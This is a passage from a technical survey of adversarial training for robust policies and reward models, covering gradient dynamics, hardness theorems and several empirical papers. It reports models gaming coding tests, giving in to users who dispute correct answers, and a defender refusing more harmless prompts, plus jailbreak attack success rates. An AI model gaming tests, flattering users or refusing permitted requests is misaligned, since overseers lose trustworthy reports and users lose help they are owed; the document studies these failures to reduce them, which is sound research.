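which is 0.25 at $\theta=0$ and 0.0066 at $\theta=5$, about 38 times smaller. If the reward player switches to $r_2$ when $\theta=5$, gradient ascent with a step size of 1 needs about 160 rounds to bring the probability of A from 99.3% down to 50%. From $\theta=10$ it needs about 22,000. Multiplicative weights with the same step size moves $\theta$ by 1 in every round, so it would take 5 rounds and 10 rounds.

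This delay alone does not cause high regret. A policy that starts at $\theta=0$ takes as long to become confident in A as it later takes to reverse, and it earns nearly 1 per round while $r_1$ lasts. With very small steps of size $\eta$, its total regret against any sequence of the two rewards is at most $(|\theta|+1)/\eta$, where $\theta$ is the final weight, and $|\theta|$ grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. The delay does more harm if the network starts confident in the wrong action, or if the designer stops training soon after a switch and deploys the last policy.

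Rewards with separate peaks are worse, because gradient ascent can get stuck on a lower peak. Suppose a single weight sets the steering angle of a car that is heading for a tree. Turning left earns 0.5, driving straight earns 0 and turning right earns 1. A car that starts by turning left earns less if it turns a little less sharply, so gradient ascent keeps it turning left forever. It earns 0.5 less per round than the best policy, so its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, even though the reward never changes. A policy with a separate probability for each direction would escape, because it could move probability from left to right without making the car more likely to drive straight. Large networks may have similar ways around obstacles, but no general theorem guarantees it.

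If the reward player is also a network, its side of the payoff can be just as irregular. In 2021 Constantinos Daskalakis, Stratis Skoulakis and Manolis Zampetakis proved that even local solutions of such games can be hard to find. They studied smooth payoffs that are neither convex for the minimizing player nor concave for the maximizing player, with linear constraints on the players' choices. At an approximate local solution, neither player can gain more than a small amount by a small move. Such a point always exists if the allowed gain is large enough relative to the size of the move, but finding one is PPAD-complete, which means it is as hard as finding an equilibrium of a general two-player game. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm for that problem.

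They also proved a limit that does not depend on any unproven conjecture. A method that can only query the payoff's value and gradient needs a number of queries exponential in the dimension, the required precision, or one of two measures of how sharply the payoff can change. A single player minimizing a smooth function can reach an approximate local minimum with far fewer queries.

The theorem allows constraints that link the two players' choices, but a policy network and a reward network have separate weights. It therefore does not show how hard the reward game is, and like other worst-case results, it does not imply that a particular training run will fail. Even if training found a local solution, the robustness guarantee would not follow, since the car that always turns left is also at a local optimum.

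### Adversaries that are too weak

A weak adversary makes a policy look more robust than it is, as the undertrained ratio estimators did in the regularization experiments. The designer can check every candidate reward if the list is short, but when the adversary is a network, the training curve looks the same whether the policy is robust or the adversary failed to find a reward on which it does badly.

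Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, measured how much the strength of the adversary's search matters. Their models score texts, either to rank search results or as reward models. The adversary edits a text, and for a reward model most attacks count as successful if a response that people rejected then outscores the one they preferred. The adversary made one edit at a time during training, following fixed recipes, but in testing it searched for up to 512 steps and tried 256 candidates at each step. The table compares an ordinary reward model with one trained against several kinds of attack at once. The averages count each failed search as 512 edits.

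| Attack on the reward model | Success, ordinary training | Success, adversarial training | Average edits, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple character and word edits | 93.3% | 62.7% | 98 → 276 |
| Gradient-guided word swaps | 95.3% | 64.7% | 94 → 272 |
| Plausible word substitutions | 99.3% | 97.0% | 49 → 83 |
| Inserting an unrelated sentence | 2.33% | 0.03% | not applicable |

Adversarial training made attacks harder but seldom impossible. Tamber and colleagues found that a smaller budget for the attack search would have made the models look more robust than they were. Training against one attack often gave little protection against another. In search rankers, for example, training against word edits sometimes made attacks that insert text more effective.

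Partial robustness still helped. Tamber and colleagues trained language models on larger versions of the ordinary and the adversarially trained reward models and had an AI judge compare the answers. The policies trained on the more robust reward model won about 46% of comparisons and lost 39% to 43%, depending on the settings, and they stayed closer to the original model. Policies trained on the reward model with the strongest adversarial training won more comparisons than they lost even though that reward model fitted held-out preference data slightly worse than the ordinary one, so its advantage did not come from a better fit to ordinary data.

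### Adversaries that are too strong

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) describes the best-known use of two neural players in control problems. Simulated robots learned to walk, hop or swim while a second network pushed them. This adversary picked forces rather than rewards and received the negative of the robot's reward. Training alternated between the two networks, holding one fixed while the other learned. Over 50 runs per task, robots trained this way had a higher average return on four locomotion tasks than robots trained normally, even when tested without an adversary.

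The designer had to limit the forces. Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces make learning unstable, and that a robot can't learn if the adversary is strong enough to prevent it from ever succeeding. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) illustrate the problem with a simulated two-legged runner in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*. They sampled 50,000 training steps and found that, with an unrestricted adversary, the robot was slumped low, tilted and barely moving in many of the sampled states, which are little use for learning to run.

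Wu and colleagues therefore add a risk term $R(s)$ to the adversary's objective, which is large when the robot is close to falling. The adversary minimizes the robot's reward plus $R(s)$, so it has less reason to push a robot that is already close to falling. On the running task, training with this adversary gave higher returns than training with one that ignored risk. An adversary that pushed harder in risky states badly destabilized training.

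After training, Wu and colleagues froze each robot and trained a new adversary against it. With the risk term and a second change that reduced disagreement between value estimates, the runner scored 300, compared with 258 for the 2017 method. Both figures have standard deviations of about 50 over only five runs, so this is weak evidence of better worst-case performance.

The risk term also changes the guarantee, because the game is no longer zero-sum in the robot's return. If the term adds between 0 and $b$ to the payoff that the adversary minimizes, the robot's true worst-case return can be up to $b$ lower than its return against an adversary that fully minimizes that payoff. A small $b$ weakens the guarantee only slightly, but it also does little to restrain the adversary.

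A reward player can also remove the learning signal by assigning the lowest possible reward everywhere. The designer can prevent this by restricting the reward class or by using decision regret as the payoff, though decision regret can stagnate.

### Games that are not really zero-sum

A similar problem arises when the two players would normally cooperate. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two players share a reward, and one trains as an adversary to expose weaknesses in the other. The adversary has an option that gives both players −1 whatever the partner does. An adversary that only minimizes the partner's reward always picks this option, and the partner can learn nothing from it.

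Lauffer and colleagues allow the adversary only policies that would be a best response to some possible partner. This rules out sabotage that no sensible partner would choose. In their example, the other player then learns to mix its two options equally and guarantees itself 0.5. To enforce the rule, they train each adversary only to cooperate with a helper network, while the helper learns which behavior to encourage so that the adversary exposes the other player's weaknesses. Training the helper requires computing how a change in it would alter the adversary's next learning step. The method also assumes that real partners will behave in ways that are best responses to some possible partner. The corresponding restriction in a reward game is to allow only rewards that somebody might plausibly intend.

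Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) ran into the same problem with language models in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*. Their attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request, and their defender should decline the harmful ones and answer the harmless ones. In a zero-sum version, the attacker would also win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a good refusal nor a useful answer. Paulus and colleagues therefore reward the attacker for getting the defender to treat a harmful request as harmless, or the reverse. A judge model checks that the rewritten request keeps its original meaning.

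Both models were trained together, starting from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The judge picks the better of two outputs instead of giving each a score. The models that generate the training examples use a moving average of recent weights. The table shows how often harmful prompts succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B on three benchmarks with fixed sets of attacks.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | Do Anything Now |
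|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Self-RedTeam, an earlier zero-sum method | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% |
| New game, trained on scores | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% |
| New game, trained on comparisons | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Same, but the attacker does not learn to attack | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Same as the fourth row, but without averaged weights | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

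The results do not isolate the benefit of leaving the zero-sum game, because the new game also uses two models, while Self-RedTeam uses one for both roles. The version trained on scores is the closest comparison, and it is only slightly better than Self-RedTeam on two of the three benchmarks. Removing the averaged weights hurt performance more than freezing the attacker's skill.

The trained defender was also better at resisting attack programs that adapted to it. Two programs that write readable prompts succeeded against it 7% and 10% of the time, down from 45% and 49%. Llama 3.1 had a much larger drop in harmless prompts answered, from 98.8% of those in WildJailbreak before training to 69.9% afterwards.

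Paulus and colleagues prove that the game has a unique equilibrium if each model can choose its output probabilities separately for every input. But then the defender's best answer to a prompt does not depend on how often the attacker sends it, so the defender could learn that answer without a game. The attacker matters in practice because it determines which prompts a limited network trains on. A policy facing a hidden reward has a harder task because it must act before it knows the true reward and may need to randomize.

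### Shared blind spots

When the adversary has the same misconceptions as the system it tests, neither side's training exposes them. Wang and colleagues hypothesize in their survey that this happens routinely, because a policy and its evaluator adapt to each other and develop the same blind spots. Experiments on reward models give this hypothesis some indirect support.

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a language model to find responses that a reward model overrates. Because the true quality of a response is unknown, this adversary looked for responses that the target model scored highly and a second reward model scored poorly. The researchers kept those with unusually large disagreement, labeled them as worse than ordinary responses, added about 1,000 of them to the preference data, and trained a new reward model from scratch. After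 two rounds, the attack stopped working, though a different adversary might still succeed.

Human raters judged that 79% to 100% of the sampled attacks against three leading reward models succeeded. Policies trained on the new reward models kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on ordinary ones. But peak performance improved only a little in a synthetic test with a known true reward. The whole procedure used 672 GPU hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training.

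Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot find responses that both reward models overrate, and one of their comparisons suggests that models from the same family may often share such errors. When the researchers attacked a 70-billion-parameter reward model based on Llama, humans judged 83% of the attacks successful and DeepSeek-R1 judged 71% successful, but a larger Llama model judged only 24% successful. The same Llama judge roughly agreed with the humans about attacks on the two other reward models.

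Disagreement between reward models also says little about the quality of ordinary responses. In the synthetic test, its correlation with the true reward was −0.05 for responses from the original model and −0.70 for those from the adversary. A variance penalty like the one Hahami and colleagues recommend may therefore add almost nothing but noise until the policy has moved far from its starting point.

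*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) replaces the second reward model with a detector. A "Hacker" model generates responses that get a high score from a fixed reward model, and an "Auditor" learns to tell these from good responses using the reward model's internal activations. The Hacker gets a higher reward if it also fools the Auditor. In the final stage, a new policy trains on the reward multiplied by a power of the Auditor's estimate that the response is genuine.

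The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B gives in to a user who disputes a correct answer, how long its responses are, and how often it games the tests on coding tasks.

| Training | Gives in to the user | Length in tokens | Games the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| Ordinary reward model | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| Bukharin and colleagues' method | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% |
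| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's responses | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

The policy trained with the Auditor was about as helpful as the one trained on the ordinary reward model and solved slightly more coding tasks (38.4% against 37.1%). Beigi and colleagues attribute their lead over Bukharin and colleagues' method to biases shared by reward models trained on the same data. The comparison with a retrained reward model is more informative because it uses responses from the same Hacker. It suggests that keeping a separate detector active during training helps.

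The Auditor may also miss errors that come from the preference data itself, because it depends on the reward model's activations. An Auditor trained to detect overlong responses was also fairly good at detecting responses that give in to users, and vice versa, but detection was little better than chance when either training or testing involved coding tasks. The Auditor also stays fixed in the final stage. Beigi and colleagues argue that it can still work because it has already faced a Hacker trying to fool it, but the final policy still gamed the tests almost five times as often as the model before reinforcement learning.

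None of the four language-model experiments plays the reward game directly:

| Experiment | The adversary chooses | How the adversary learns |
|---|---|---|
| Tamber and colleagues | Edits to a text | It follows fixed recipes |
| Paulus and colleagues | Prompts | Together with the defender |
| Bukharin and colleagues | Responses | In two separate rounds |
| Beigi and colleagues | Responses | Together with the Auditor, before the final policy trains |

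Their main results cover attack success, test scores and judges' preferences, but not the duality gap or regret. They show that adversarial training can help in practice, but not how close either player came to optimal play.

### Cycling and forgetting

Two networks can cycle just as players in a matrix game do. Networks can also forget. Hedge's weights reflect the whole history of losses, but when a network trains only on its current opponent, new updates can overwrite what it learned against earlier ones.

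The evidence for cycling in these experiments is indirect. In the attacker-defender game, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak was 8.5% with averaged weights and 49.5% without them. Paulus and colleagues suggest that the models overfit to recent changes, which would be consistent with either cycling or ordinary instability in reinforcement learning. For robot control, Wu and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Kaiqing Zhang and colleagues showing that adversarial training can be unstable or fail to converge even with linear dynamics and quadratic costs.

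A designer could test for forgetting by saving both networks at regular intervals and playing every saved policy against every saved adversary. If late policies lose to early adversaries, training has undone earlier progress. In a reward game this test takes little compute, because the designer can score recorded episodes under every saved reward.

### Populations of past opponents

Population methods store earlier opponents and keep training against them. *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) uses *policy space response oracles*, a version of the double oracle method that finds best responses with reinforcement learning. Each new policy trains against a mixture of the stored adversaries, and each new adversary trains against a mixture of the stored policies. The method outputs a mixture of the stored policies, so it does not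 rely on the last one. Liang and colleagues report greater robustness than earlier methods on five simulated robots, against adversaries that disturbed the robots' observations or actions. They trained new adversaries from scratch to attack each trained robot, which is a stricter test than reusing the adversaries from training.

They prove convergence to an approximate equilibrium only for fixed-length episodes with finitely many actions, but the robots' actions are continuous. In the worst case, the algorithm has to add every deterministic policy before it finishes, and they note in their 2023 paper that this can take exponentially long.

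The method also assumes that reinforcement learning finds good responses. Suppose the game between the stored networks has value $v'$ and neither new player improves on it. If policy training comes within $\varepsilon_P$ of the best response's value and adversary training within $\varepsilon_R$, the duality gap of the stored mixtures is at most $\varepsilon_P+\varepsilon_R$. The designer does not know either number, so when reinforcement learning finds no improvement, the designer cannot tell whether none exists or training is stuck, like the car that turns left.

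Storing an opponent's past responses takes less memory than storing whole opponents. Beigi and colleagues train the Auditor on a mixture of current and past Hacker responses and describe this as a form of fictitious play, in which a player responds to the average of the opponent's past choices. However, their program stores only responses that the Auditor failed to detect, and discards them once the Auditor learns to recognize them. This concentrates training on the remaining errors, but the stored responses no longer represent the average opponent, and the Auditor could later forget how to recognize the discarded ones.

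### Slower updates for one player

If one player changes slowly, the other has time to respond to a nearly fixed opponent. Beigi and colleagues train the Hacker against a copy of the Auditor that moves only 0.5% of the way towards the latest version at each update. The copy therefore reflects roughly the last 200 updates. Paulus and colleagues average over a much shorter span. Both methods average successive weights of one network, which usually differ much less than the weights of separately trained networks. The average is therefore more likely to be a sensible model, but it is still not the average of the policies.

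Theory supports slow updates for one player when the fast player's problem is concave, even if the slow player's is non-convex. In 2020 Tianyi Lin, Chi Jin and Michael Jordan proved that in such games, simultaneous gradient steps of suitably different sizes find a point where the slow player's worst-case payoff is approximately stationary, meaning that small changes to its strategy would bring almost no gain.

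A reward game with a short list of candidate rewards satisfies this condition if the policy network is the slow player, because the payoff is linear in the reward player's mixture. A designer should therefore update the reward player quickly and the policy slowly. If the reward player is itself a deep network, its problem is generally not concave and the theorem does not apply. Even a stationary point may be a poor local optimum for the policy.

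### No-regret learning with an optimization oracle

Low regret is possible in non-convex problems if the player can call an oracle, a program that finds a nearly best choice for any payoff function it is given. *Solving Robust MDPs through No-Regret Dynamics* (Guha, 2023) applies this idea to an adversary that picks transition probabilities. In each round, the policy player uses the oracle to find the policy with the highest sum of past returns plus a random noise term. This method is called *follow the perturbed leader*, and the noise stops the adversary from predicting the next policy. The adversary then sees the policy and searches for the worst environment for it.

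With a table of states, Guha uses projected gradient descent as the oracle. For a single fixed environment, the return has no local maxima below the global one, even though it is not concave in the action probabilities. This follows from a property called gradient dominance: if a policy is worse than the best one, some small change improves it in proportion to the shortfall. The proportion depends on how evenly episodes start across the states. If the best policy spends 10% of its time in a state where only 0.1% of episodes start, the constant in Guha's bound is at least 1,000 for $\gamma=0.9$, and the number of gradient steps needed grows with the square of that constant.

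Guha's theorem gives an error of order $1/\sqrt T+1/\sqrt{T_O}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds and $T_O$ is the number of gradient steps in each call to the oracle. Ignoring constants, reducing each term to 0.01 takes 10,000 rounds of 10,000 steps each. Small grid-world experiments roughly matched the predicted rate in $T$. The theorem covers only the mixture of all policies, although Guha describes the later policies as more and more robust.

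The theorem is stated for any convex set of environments, which is too broad. Suppose an unknown number $w$ is both the probability of moving from the first room to the second and the probability that the second room gives a reward of 0.2 instead of 1. Staying in the first room gives no reward, so the expected reward is $w(1-0.8w)$. The worst case is $w=0$, where the expected reward is 0, but if the adversary's gradient search starts above $w=0.625$, it ends at $w=1$, where the expected reward is 0.2. The same thing happens if a few episodes start in the second room. Gradient dominance for the adversary needs a stronger condition, such as uncertainty that is independent in each state. The policy player has a similar problem, because a sum of returns from different environments is not the return of any single process.

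Both difficulties disappear if the adversary can change only the reward and the environment is small and known. The sum of past returns is then the return under the sum of past rewards, so finding the best policy is an ordinary planning problem. Finding the worst reward means minimizing a linear function. The perturbed method is mainly useful here when the reward class is too large for Hedge and the reward player best-responds instead.

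For a policy network, the oracle would have to be a training run that reliably gets close to the best return for any reward. The algorithm's regret guarantee therefore holds only if the non-convex training problem can already be solved for any single reward.
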